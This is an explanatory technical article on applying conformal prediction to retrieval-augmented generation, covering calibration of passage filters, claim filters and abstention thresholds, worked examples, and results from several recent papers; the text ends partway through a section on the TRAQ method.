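# Conformal guarantees for factuality and abstention in retrieval-augmented generation

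## How conformal calibration turns a score into a guarantee

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents for each question and gives them to a language model before it writes an answer. Without retrieval, the model can use only what training stored in its parameters. Retrieval adds an outside collection, such as an encyclopaedia or a company's files, which the owner can change without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues described the combination in 2020, and many industrial applications now use it.

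Good documents can make answers more accurate, but nothing in retrieval-augmented generation limits how often the answers are wrong. The retriever may return a passage that only looks relevant, and the model may misread a good passage or add something that no passage contains. Developers track these failures with evaluation scores, such as the share of past answers that the documents support. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on questions that need several documents, points out that an evaluation score describes how a system behaves but does not by itself give a rule for deciding which statements to keep so that errors stay below a chosen rate.

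Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. The user supplies a function that rates outputs, a sample of examples with known right answers, and a tolerable error rate. The method returns a cut-off on the rating, with a proof that errors stay within that rate. The proof holds regardless of the quality of the model or the rating function, but it relies on an assumption about the data that causes much of the practical difficulty.

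### One query through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "How much parental leave do part-time staff get, and who approves it?" The retriever scores every passage in the company's files for similarity to the question and returns the top five. Four come from the current staff handbook and the fifth from an old edition. The language model reads all five and answers that part-time staff get sixteen weeks, that pay during leave follows contracted hours, and that the line manager approves the request. A further step splits this answer into three claims that can be checked separately. The current handbook supports the claims about length and pay, but the claim about the line manager comes from the old edition and is now false.

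A threshold can act at three places along this path:

- On passages: the system drops every passage whose similarity score is too low, before the model reads anything. A good cut-off would have kept out the old handbook.
- On claims: a scorer rates each claim, and the system deletes the doubtful ones. The employee would then see the length of the leave and the rule on pay, and nothing about approval.
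- On the whole answer: the system computes one confidence rating and either shows the answer or abstains.

Researchers have built conformal methods for each stage of retrieval-augmented generation. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists several. Conflare calibrates the similarity threshold so that the retrieved text contains the true answer with a user-specified confidence, Conformal-RAG filters claims, and TRAQ calibrates both the retriever and the generator. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) apply a conformal threshold to the retrieved passages, then rate the final answer with a separate classifier based on the model's internal attention patterns.

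In all of these methods, the hard part is choosing the score threshold. A language model's rating of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of being right, and a similarity of 0.7 is not a probability. Calibration uses examples where the truth is known to measure how the scores relate to correctness.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version in general use is called split conformal prediction because the examples used to set the threshold are separate from the data used to build the model and the scorer. The running example here is claim filtering. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to apply the method to it.

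Let the system keep every claim rated above a threshold $t$ and delete the rest, so that a higher $t$ is stricter. The procedure is then:

1. Collect $n$ past queries, run them through the system exactly as it will run in service, and label every claim as true or false. This is the calibration set.
2. For each query $i$, compute a conformal score $r_i$: the lowest threshold at which the filtered answer contains no false claim, and goes on containing none at every stricter threshold.
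3. Sort the $n$ conformal scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an error level $\alpha$ and take the score ranked $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value, $\hat q$, becomes the threshold for all new queries.

In the parental-leave example, suppose the scorer rates the claim about length 0.9, the claim about pay 0.6 and the false claim about approval 0.7. The system deletes the false claim once the threshold reaches 0.7, so the query's conformal score is 0.7. At that threshold it also deletes the true claim about pay, which the scorer rated lower. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible conformal score. Every query has a conformal score, because the system deletes all claims at the strictest threshold and an empty response contains no false ones.

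Let $r_{n+1}$ be the conformal score of a new query. We can't compute it without labels for the new answer, but it is still well defined. If $r_{n+1} \le \hat q$, then $\hat q$ is at least as strict as the lowest safe threshold for this query, so the filtered answer contains no false claim. The remaining step of the proof is to find the probability that $r_{n+1} \le \hat q$.

Put all $n+1$ scores in order, the new one included, and assume for the moment that no two are equal. The new score is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places. It lies at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, which is to say when it occupies one of the first $k$ places. Therefore

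$$P(r_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the rank is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. The system uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold, and the probability that the new score falls at or below it is exactly 90/100.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the new query also has a place in the ordering. With ten labelled queries and a 90% target, it gives $\lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$, which selects the largest of the ten scores. The new score falls at or below that one with probability 10/11, about 91%. Choosing the ninth score because nine out of ten is 90% would give a probability of only 9/11, about 82%.

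When no scores tie, rounding up leaves the probability at most $1/(n+1)$ above $1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise it further, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) bounds the extra amount by the chance that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Ties will occur often when a scorer rates a language model's claims on a five-point scale. The guarantee still holds, but the filter may delete more claims than the target required.

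The formula also fixes the smallest usable calibration set. The rank $k$ must not exceed $n$, since there is no hundredth score in a list of ninety-nine. The condition $(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n$ rearranges to

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 ,$$

which gives 9 labelled queries for $\alpha = 0.10$, 19 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 99 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Below that size, convention sets the threshold to infinity: a claim filter deletes everything and a passage filter keeps everything. Both satisfy the guarantee and neither is of any use. At exactly the minimum size the threshold is the largest score in the sample, so one bad answer, or one labelling mistake, can decide how the whole system behaves.

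### Exchangeability, and where the proof uses it

The claim that the new score is "equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places" is the only step that depends on the data, and it rests on exchangeability. Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma .$$

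Here each $Z_i$ is a query together with its correct answer. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. Exchangeability holds by construction if a team shuffles last month's query log, labels 99 entries and treats a hundredth as the "new" query, but it may fail if the hundredth arrives next month from a different mix of users.

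The rest of the argument is arithmetic or follows from the definition of the conformal score. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or the scorer to be good. A scorer that rated claims at random would still produce a valid threshold, but it would be so strict that most true claims would be removed along with the false ones. The quality of the scorer determines how much content is kept at the error rate set by calibration.

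The guarantee also requires the team to fix the scorer before looking at the calibration set, or at least to build it from separate data. This condition is easy to violate without noticing. In an exercise from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, a team calibrates two models on the same examples, then deploys whichever made smaller errors on those examples. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration examples influenced the choice and the new example did not. A team that rewrites its scoring prompt until the calibration results look good has made the same mistake and needs newly labeled examples.

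### What a marginal guarantee leaves open

The probability $1-\alpha$ is an average over all possible queries and calibration sets, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it does not mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors.

Suppose 90% of queries are about everyday topics and 10% are about obscure ones. After filtering, 5% of answers to the everyday queries and 55% of answers to the obscure ones contain a false claim. The overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10$, so the guarantee at $\alpha = 0.10$ holds, even though a person who asks only obscure questions gets an answer with a false claim more than half the time.

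Empty responses cause a similar problem because they count as factual and so help to meet the target. If the filter empties half of all responses and 10% of all responses contain a false claim, then 20% of the non-empty responses contain one.

No useful method can guarantee $1-\alpha$ for every individual query if queries vary continuously, so that no exact query ever recurs, and the method must work for every possible distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in the textbook. The proof takes any query $x$ and any answer $y$ and imagines a second world, identical to the real one except that, with some tiny probability, the query is exactly $x$ and the truth is exactly $y$. A calibration set of size $n$ will almost never reveal the difference, so the method must behave the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it must allow for $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ whenever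 $x$ comes up. Since $y$ was arbitrary, the method must allow for every answer that often. For a RAG system, allowing for every answer is equivalent to asserting nothing.

The result still allows weaker guarantees. If the team defines groups of queries in advance and has enough examples from each, calibration can hold separately within each group.

### Conformal risk control: bounding an average loss

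Split conformal prediction counts each response as either acceptable or not. A graded measure, such as the share of relevant passages that the retriever missed, often fits better. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines a loss as a number that is high when an output is bad, and the risk as the average loss over queries.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such losses. Let $\lambda$ be a setting of the system, with larger values more cautious, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on query $i$ at that setting. Caution runs in opposite directions at different stages: for passages it means keeping more, for claims it means keeping fewer. With $B$ for the largest possible loss, the rule takes $\hat\lambda$ to be the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

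$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

and the guarantee is $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$. In words: choose the least cautious setting that would keep the average within $\alpha$ even if the new query turned out as badly as possible.

Four conditions apply. The losses must be exchangeable and must never exceed $B$. The most cautious setting must be safe, with a loss of at most $\alpha$ on every query. And the loss must be monotone, which here means that it never rises as $\lambda$ grows. (The proof also needs a technical continuity property, which threshold rules can satisfy.)

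With a loss of 1 for a response that contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the number of bad calibration responses plus one must be at most 10, so nine may fail and the threshold is again the 90th score. In practice, the method's risk is also fairly close to the target. On a medical image task with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 0.10, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a mean risk of 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits.

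The proof uses monotonicity to compare $\hat\lambda$ with an ideal setting $\lambda'$ chosen with the new query's loss already known. By exchangeability, the average loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The rule above assumes the worst about the new query, so $\hat\lambda$ is always at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. Under monotonicity, more caution never increases the loss, so the average loss at $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$. Without monotonicity, this last step fails.

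Some of the most natural losses in RAG fail this condition because they can rise as the filter gets stricter. One is the share of kept claims that are false. In the parental-leave answer, this share starts at one in three. A stricter threshold deletes the claim about pay, which is true but has the lowest rating, and the share rises to one in two. Dividing the number of false claims kept by the original number of claims avoids this problem, because deleting a claim can't increase the first number and doesn't change the second.

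Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the rule's risk comes arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) studied the case where the rule picks from a list of $m$ candidate settings. With many candidates, an unsafe one is likely to look safe on the calibration set by luck, and the rule picks it. They proved that the risk exceeds the target by at most order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$ if the data are independent and the last candidate's average loss is within $\alpha$. With 100 candidates and losses between 0 and 1, their bound on this excess is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 for 10,000. So with 1,000 labelled queries and a target of 0.10, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most 0.156. They also showed that no analysis can prove a better rate for the rule in general.

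A cruder repair, which needs no new theory, replaces each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, $\tilde L_i(\lambda) = \sup_{\lambda' \ge \lambda} L_i(\lambda')$. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so the guarantee for monotone losses applies to it and therefore to the original. This makes the method needlessly cautious when the original loss moves up and down a lot. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal score already includes this repair, because it counts a threshold as safe only if every stricter threshold is also safe.

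### Learn then Test: a bound with stated confidence

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both average over the calibration sets that a team might have drawn. A team has only one, and an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a different form of guarantee. The user picks a risk limit $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the method returns a setting for which

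$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $R(\lambda)$ is the true average loss at setting $\lambda$ and the probability is over the draw of the calibration set.

The method treats each setting as a hypothesis to refute. The team fixes a list of candidates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ in advance. For each one it starts from the assumption that the setting is unsafe, $H_j: R(\lambda_j) > \alpha$, and computes a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing calibration losses this low if the assumption were true. For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use

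$$p_j = \min\Big( e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_j, \alpha),\, \alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n \hat R_j \rceil\big) \Big),$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the average calibration loss at $\lambda_j$, $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is a binomial variable, and $h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. When the loss is only ever 0 or 1, the binomial probability alone, without the factor $e$, is enough.

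Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the method has to correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction accepts a setting only if $p_j \le \delta/N$. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The team chooses an order without looking at the calibration data, normally starting with the most cautious setting, then tests each candidate at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The guarantee covers every setting accepted before that point, so the team can pick the one that keeps the most content, even if it measures that on the same calibration set.

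The method does not require a monotone loss, but the calibration examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new queries, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. The method may also accept no setting.

The added confidence leaves less content in the responses, because the threshold must allow fewer calibration failures. With 99 labelled queries and $\alpha = 0.10$, split conformal prediction accepts a threshold at which nine calibration responses contain a false claim. With $\delta = 0.10$, fixed-sequence testing allows at most five, because five failures give a p-value of 0.061 and six give 0.123. Bonferroni over 100 candidates allows one. The minimum sample size also grows, because even with no failures the p-value is $0.9^n$, which first drops below 0.10 at $n = 22$.

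Learn then Test suits the choice between answering and abstaining, where the aim is to limit the share of wrong answers among those given. That share can rise as the system becomes more cautious, since a stricter threshold may withhold correct answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues handled the same problem in image classification by computing each p-value only from the examples that the classifier would have answered. They used 5,000 calibration images and discarded any threshold that left fewer than 25 of them answered, since that is too few to certify much.

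A guarantee on average is possible for this problem too. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaced monotonicity with stability, meaning that adding or removing one example hardly changes the risk at the chosen threshold. For exchangeable data he proved that accuracy among the answers given is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

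where $K$ is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one example drops out. The team can estimate $\mathbb{E}[K]$ by resampling its own calibration data. Angelopoulos expects it to be small when the scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones reasonably well, so here, unlike in split conformal prediction, the quality of the scorer affects the guarantee itself.

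## Choosing which retrieved passages to keep

Most systems already filter passages crudely, by keeping a fixed number, such as the top five or twenty, or every passage above some similarity score. A strict setting can lose the evidence the model needs, while a loose one surrounds it with passages that only look relevant. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured both effects and found that retrieving more passages gave the model the right source more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined.

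A conformal filter computes the cut-off from labelled queries. Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version in *CONFLARE*. They collect questions that the document collection can answer, either from users or by having a language model write them from sampled documents. For each question, they go down the ranked passages to the first one that contains an answer and record its similarity to the question. They then choose an error level, say 5%, and set the cut-off at the similarity that 95% of the recorded values reach. For a new question, the system retrieves every passage above that cut-off, however many there are.

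Rouzrokh and colleagues released software for this but did not measure how often the retrieved text contained the answer. Their pseudocode takes a percentile without the $n+1$ correction, so it can fall slightly short of the target when the calibration set is small. They warned that a low error level, or a retriever that separates topics poorly, could return more text than the model can take in.

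### At least one passage, or every passage

Let $a(q,p)$ be the distance between query $q$ and passage $p$, for example one minus their cosine similarity, so that a low value means a close match. The filter keeps a passage when $a(q,p) \le \tau$. Annotators mark the passages that contain evidence for the query, and these are its gold passages, $G(q)$. The conformal score of a calibration query is the smallest $\tau$ that would have kept the evidence the user needs, which can mean either of two things:

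$$r_i^{\text{one}} = \min_{p \in G(q_i)} a(q_i,p), \qquad r_i^{\text{all}} = \max_{p \in G(q_i)} a(q_i,p).$$

Split conformal prediction then sets $\tau$ from these scores. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, at least one gold passage is kept if the team used the minimum, and all of them are kept if it used the maximum.

Suppose the staff handbook gives the length of parental leave in a passage at distance 0.2 and names the approver in another at distance 0.5. If an employee asks about both, a cut-off of 0.3 drops the second passage, and with it the evidence for half of the question, but still counts as a success under the minimum. The minimum suits questions that any one good passage can answer, or a reviewer who wants something to check. Questions that need several documents require the maximum.

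Calibrating with the maximum makes the filter keep many more passages. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) compared the maximum with the minimum on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia articles. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and the minimum, the filter kept 3.26 passages per claim on average. It kept at least one gold passage for 92.1% of claims, but every gold passage for only 45.7%. Calibrating with the maximum raised the share of claims with every gold passage to 91.6%, and the average number of passages to 8.31.

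Conformal risk control allows an intermediate guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to bound the expected share of true items that a filter misses. For passages, this share is the loss $1 - |G \cap K|/|G|$, where $G$ is the set of gold passages and $K$ is the set of passages kept. Keeping more passages never increases this loss, so the method applies directly. A query that loses one of its ten gold passages has a loss of only 0.1. But the bound is on the average over queries, so a filter that drops all the evidence for 10% of queries and none for the rest also meets a target of 0.10.

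The cut-off can also apply to rank. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a query's conformal score is the rank of its first relevant passage, and the system returns the same number of passages for every new query. The paper tests this on 97 web-search queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks, using 40 queries for calibration and BM25, a standard keyword-matching retriever. At an 80% target, the filter returned 10.5 passages on average and included a relevant one 81.6% of the time. At a 90% target, it returned 16.8 passages on average and included a relevant one about 90% of the time.

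Using ranks also reduces the labelling needed. The threshold is a single value in the sorted list, so the team does not need the exact scores of its hardest queries. Yu and colleagues check the top passage of every query, then the second passage of every query still unresolved, and so on, stopping when no remaining label could change the threshold. At the 80% target, this took 174 relevance judgements on average and gave the same thresholds as finishing one query before starting the next, which took 261.

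### What filtering does to the prompt and the answer

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a conformal filter removes and whether the answers get worse. They split documents retrieved from two news collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, into snippets of about 500 characters. Calibration and test snippets came from different topics. NeuCLIR provided 1,440 snippets for calibration and 740 for testing, and RAGTIME provided 1,710 and 560. The researchers scored the snippets in two ways, by cosine similarity from the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and by a relevance rating between 0 and 1 from GPT-4o. Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct supplied the relevance labels, and the researchers reviewed a tenth of them by hand.

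Their guarantee is defined over snippets rather than queries. The filter keeps a relevant snippet with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but some queries can still lose all their relevant snippets. For example, if one query has nine relevant snippets and another has one, a filter that keeps the nine and drops the one retains 90% of the relevant snippets but leaves half of the queries with none.

Counting snippets also weakens the proof. Splitting by topic is the right test because real users will bring new topics, but calibration snippets then share topics with one another and never with the test snippet, so swapping a calibration snippet with the test snippet would change the joint distribution. Exchangeability is therefore only an approximation for single snippets, though it is plausible for whole topics.

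For error levels from 0.05 to 0.40, both scorers met or slightly exceeded the target coverage on both collections, so the approximation did no visible harm. GPT-4o used only a few round values for its ratings, so its coverage moved in steps and stayed near 85–87% over a range of targets.

Chakraborty and colleagues then had the same Llama model write answers from the filtered snippets, on NeuCLIR only. The answer score in this table is ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with facts human annotators listed for the topic. Answers from unfiltered snippets scored 0.69.

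| Error level | Context removed, embedding scorer | Answer score | Context removed, GPT-4o scorer | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

The improvements at 0.05 and 0.10 are statistically significant but amount to one to three points. The stronger result is that the filter could remove more than half of the context without making the answers measurably worse.

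They also tried ordinary cut-offs. Keeping the top 30 snippets removed 30% of the context and preserved 76% of the relevant snippets. A fixed cosine similarity cut-off of 0.50 also preserved 76% but removed 35%, the same amount that a conformal filter removed at a 90% target. A conformal cut-off on cosine similarity is itself a fixed cosine cut-off, so with the same embeddings, two such rules that remove the same amount of text should keep nearly the same snippets. Part of the gap between the 76% and the conformal figure probably arises because the 76% is an average over queries, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the conformal figure pools all snippets. Calibration finds the cut-off for a chosen target without trial and error on the test data, but it doesn't make the scorer better at ranking snippets.

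### How the retriever affects the guarantee

Geissler and colleagues tested a similar filter on more varied data, with mixed results. They used Natural Questions (real search queries) and the twelve RAGBench datasets. BM25 retrieved ten chunks per question, and they calibrated the filter at $\alpha = 0.10$ on chunks from the correct source. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then answered from the chunks that passed, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. These models are old, so the direction of the changes matters more than the absolute scores.

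| Dataset | Questions with at least one chunk above the cut-off | Consistent answers, no filter | Consistent answers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

The team uses the first column of figures as a diagnostic. If every question had a correct chunk among its ten, about 90% of questions or more should have a chunk above the cut-off. Far fewer did on the finance datasets, where filtering made the answers worse. On TAT-QA, the filter accepted either all ten chunks or none, so it left nearly two questions in five with no retrieved text. That alone could account for much of the sixteen-point drop.

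Geissler and colleagues trace the problem to the ten-chunk limit, because calibration can use only the correct chunks that BM25 ranked in the top ten. If the retriever often ranks the correct chunk eleventh or lower, the calibration scores leave out failures that will occur on new questions. Reranking the chunks with a second model caused the opposite error, because correct chunks then filled so many of the top ten places that the filter accepted more than calibration predicted. The team considers that result too optimistic, since the incorrect chunks had already dropped out of the pool. A developer who changes the retriever, the reranker or the number of chunks therefore needs to recalibrate and recheck the diagnostic.

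Their paper also misstates the guarantee as the probability that a chunk above the cut-off is correct. Calibration on correct chunks instead bounds the probability that a correct chunk scores above the cut-off. For example, if one of ten chunks is correct and the cut-off passes 90% of correct chunks and half of incorrect ones, then on average 0.9 correct and 4.5 incorrect chunks pass, so only one in six of the "trusted" chunks is correct. Jenkins and Cardei measured both quantities on VitaminC and found that at 92.1% coverage, only 44.5% of the kept passages were gold.

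Using a single similarity cut-off also assumes that a given similarity means roughly the same thing for every query. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, and had Qwen3.6-27B answer from the top five results. For three retrievers, a higher top similarity meant a lower chance of a correct answer. With the Qwen2 retriever, answering only the 10% of queries with the highest top similarity gave 39.1% accuracy, 26 points lower than answering every query. Calibration on such a score would still be valid, but the cut-off would have to be very loose to keep the evidence. A cut-off on rank avoids comparing similarities between queries, but it keeps as many passages for an easy query as for a hard one.

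### Separate thresholds for support and refutation

Some passages support a claim and others contradict it, and a filter calibrated only on supporting evidence may drop the contradicting passages, so Jenkins and Cardei calibrate a separate threshold for each type. An entailment model estimates the probability $p^+$ that a passage supports a claim and the probability $p^-$ that it contradicts it. The corresponding distances are $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$. Each threshold is calibrated on the claims that have gold evidence of that type, using the smallest distance among each claim's gold passages. The method returns one set of supporting passages and one set of refuting passages.

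One claim in the VitaminC dataset is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases, and another gives 40,627. The method places the first revision in the support set and the second in the refutation set, so a reader sees that the sources disagree.

For claims that have a gold passage, each set contains one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The two error probabilities add up to at most $2\alpha$, so both sets contain one with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. Calibrating each side at $\alpha = 0.05$ therefore guarantees at least 90% for the pair. Jenkins and Cardei checked this on 1,196 claims with evidence on both sides and found a joint rate of 92.1%.

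The main test used 2,000 claims for calibration and 2,000 others for testing, with six unrelated passages added to each claim's pool. With a 0.90 target, the conformal filter's coverage was 0.921 for support and 0.929 for refutation. An uncalibrated cut-off at a probability of 0.7 reached only 0.752 for support. A fixed cut-off tuned on the test data matched the conformal filter at about 0.91 coverage and kept 3.07 passages per claim, compared with the filter's 3.26.

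Results were worse on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset. Support coverage fell to 0.833 and refutation coverage to 0.815 at the same 0.90 target. At a target of 0.80, refutation coverage was 0.673, the largest shortfall in the paper. The thresholds came from FEVER's own claims, so calibration on a different dataset cannot be the cause. Jenkins and Cardei suspect that claims vary in difficulty from one Wikipedia page to another, and that taking calibration and test claims in file order gave the two samples different mixes of pages. Over five shuffled draws, support coverage averaged 0.886 and refutation coverage 0.836, both still below 0.90, so shuffling did not remove the whole mismatch. Grouping pages by the first letter of their names and setting a separate threshold for each group raised support coverage from 0.833 to 0.869, but the researchers chose this repair after seeing the shortfall.

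Support coverage can move far from its guaranteed level when a threshold calibrated on one dataset is used on another. The FEVER threshold gave 0.779 support coverage on VitaminC, and the VitaminC threshold gave 0.935 on FEVER. Coverage was lower on VitaminC because the FEVER threshold is much stricter. It sets the maximum distance at 0.405, which admits only passages with a support probability of at least 0.595, so it misses evidence on VitaminC. The VitaminC threshold sets the maximum at 0.918, which admits anything above 0.082 and so keeps almost every passage on FEVER. The extra coverage on FEVER is accidental, and a team can't count on it for a third dataset.

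Changing the scorer reduced coverage less. With an entailment model that had not been trained on FEVER, support coverage on VitaminC averaged 0.873 over five draws, and the sets grew from 3.26 to 6.71 passages. The system derives its verdict from the two sets. It returns "supported" or "refuted" if only one set contains passages, compares the strongest passage on each side if both do, and abstains if both are empty. The conformal guarantee does not cover this verdict, and the weaker scorer reduced its accuracy much more, from 0.898 to 0.516. Requiring a wider margin between the two sides lowered accuracy further.

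### Queries with no evidence in the pool

Every guarantee above for gold passages applies to queries that have some. If the retriever has missed all of the evidence, no cut-off on the retrieved passages can bring it back. Let $m$ be the share of queries with no evidence in the pool. Then

$$P(\text{evidence kept}) = (1-m)\,P(\text{evidence kept} \mid \text{evidence in pool}) \ge (1-m)(1-\alpha).$$

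If retrieval finds no gold passage for 30% of queries ($m = 0.30$) and the filter is calibrated to 90% coverage on the rest ($\alpha = 0.10$), the guarantee across all queries is only $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, or 63%. Stricter calibration helps little, because even a filter that never drops a gold passage reaches only 70%. If only 5% of queries lack evidence, the team can reach 90% overall by calibrating the filter to $0.90/0.95$, or about 94.7%.

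Rouzrokh and colleagues and Jenkins and Cardei leave queries without evidence out of the calibration set, so their guarantees apply only to queries that have evidence. Yu and colleagues keep these queries and give them an infinite conformal score, because no cut-off would have returned a relevant passage. Their guarantee covers all queries. It bounds by $\alpha$ the probability that the threshold is finite and the returned passages contain nothing relevant. However, too many queries without evidence make the threshold infinite, and the system then returns the whole pool with no assurance that it contains anything relevant. With 99 calibration queries and $\alpha = 0.10$, this happens if ten of them lack evidence.

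The same paper has an example close to that boundary, using candidate solutions to maths problems instead of passages. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and 9.6% of problems had no correct one. At $\alpha = 0.10$ the threshold was finite in only 57% of random splits, and the filter returned 198 candidates on average. This is inconvenient, but a team can at least learn from an infinite threshold that its retriever, or here its generator, can't support the target.

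Retrievers often miss evidence that a question needs. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a study from JPMorgan Chase, retrieved 500 documents per query with a mix of keyword and embedding search. This found 77.2% of the gold evidence on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four documents, and 86.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions need two. A stronger embedding model from OpenAI reached 85.4% on MuSiQue. These are percentages of documents, not queries, and a question that needs all its documents fails if one is missing. Reranking can't help, because it only reorders what the retriever has found. Joshi and colleagues had a language model write follow-up questions about topics missing from the first answer and sent those to the same retriever, which raised the share on MuSiQue to 90.1% with about 238 documents. This takes 250 to 500 model calls per query, so they recommend it for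 periodic audits of a sample.

In a smaller test, *Beyond Top-K* (2026) counted failed answers to 51 questions, five of which had no answer in the source document. The gold evidence never reached the model in 15 of the failures with mixed retrieval, 13 with embeddings alone and 7 with BM25. Those 15 failures are 29% of the 51 questions, about the rate in the calculation above.

Even a relevant passage may not contain enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, they found that 55.4% of sampled MuSiQue questions came with insufficient context. Without sufficient context, the models of that time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They still answered correctly 35–62%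 of the time, but the passage guarantee contributed nothing to those correct answers.

Jenkins and Cardei tested their conformal filter in a live pipeline. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, used BM25 to retrieve eight passages for each from a corpus of 15,000, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer. The answers yielded 194 claims, 170 of which were remarks about missing context. Claude Fable 5 labelled every pair of claim and passage, and by its labels 176 of the 194 claims had no supporting passage. When evidence was present, the filter kept a supporting passage for 17 of the 18 claims that had one and a refuting passage for 35 of 36. But the system labelled 54.5% of the unsupported claims as supported, and it did not abstain on any of the 142 claims that had neither supporting nor refuting evidence.

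This is unsurprising because the system abstains only when both sets are empty, and under the VitaminC cut-off a passage needs a support probability of just 0.082 to enter the support set. Almost any eight passages will include one that qualifies. VitaminC has no claims without evidence, so the problem could not have shown up in calibration. On FEVER, where about a third of the test claims lack evidence and the support cut-off is much stricter, the same rule abstained on 73% of them.

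## Bounding the error of the whole pipeline

A guarantee on retrieved passages covers only the model's input. The filter may keep the right passage for 95% of questions, but the model can still misread it. To bound the error of the final answer, a team can calibrate each stage and add up the error levels, or calibrate once on the final output.

### Adding the errors of two stages

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, took the additive route. Their system returns a set of answers instead of a single one:

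1. A calibrated similarity cut-off lets the most relevant passage through with probability at least $1-\alpha_R$.
2. For each passage that gets through, the model answers the question 30 times, and the system groups answers that mean the same. A group's confidence is its share of the 30.
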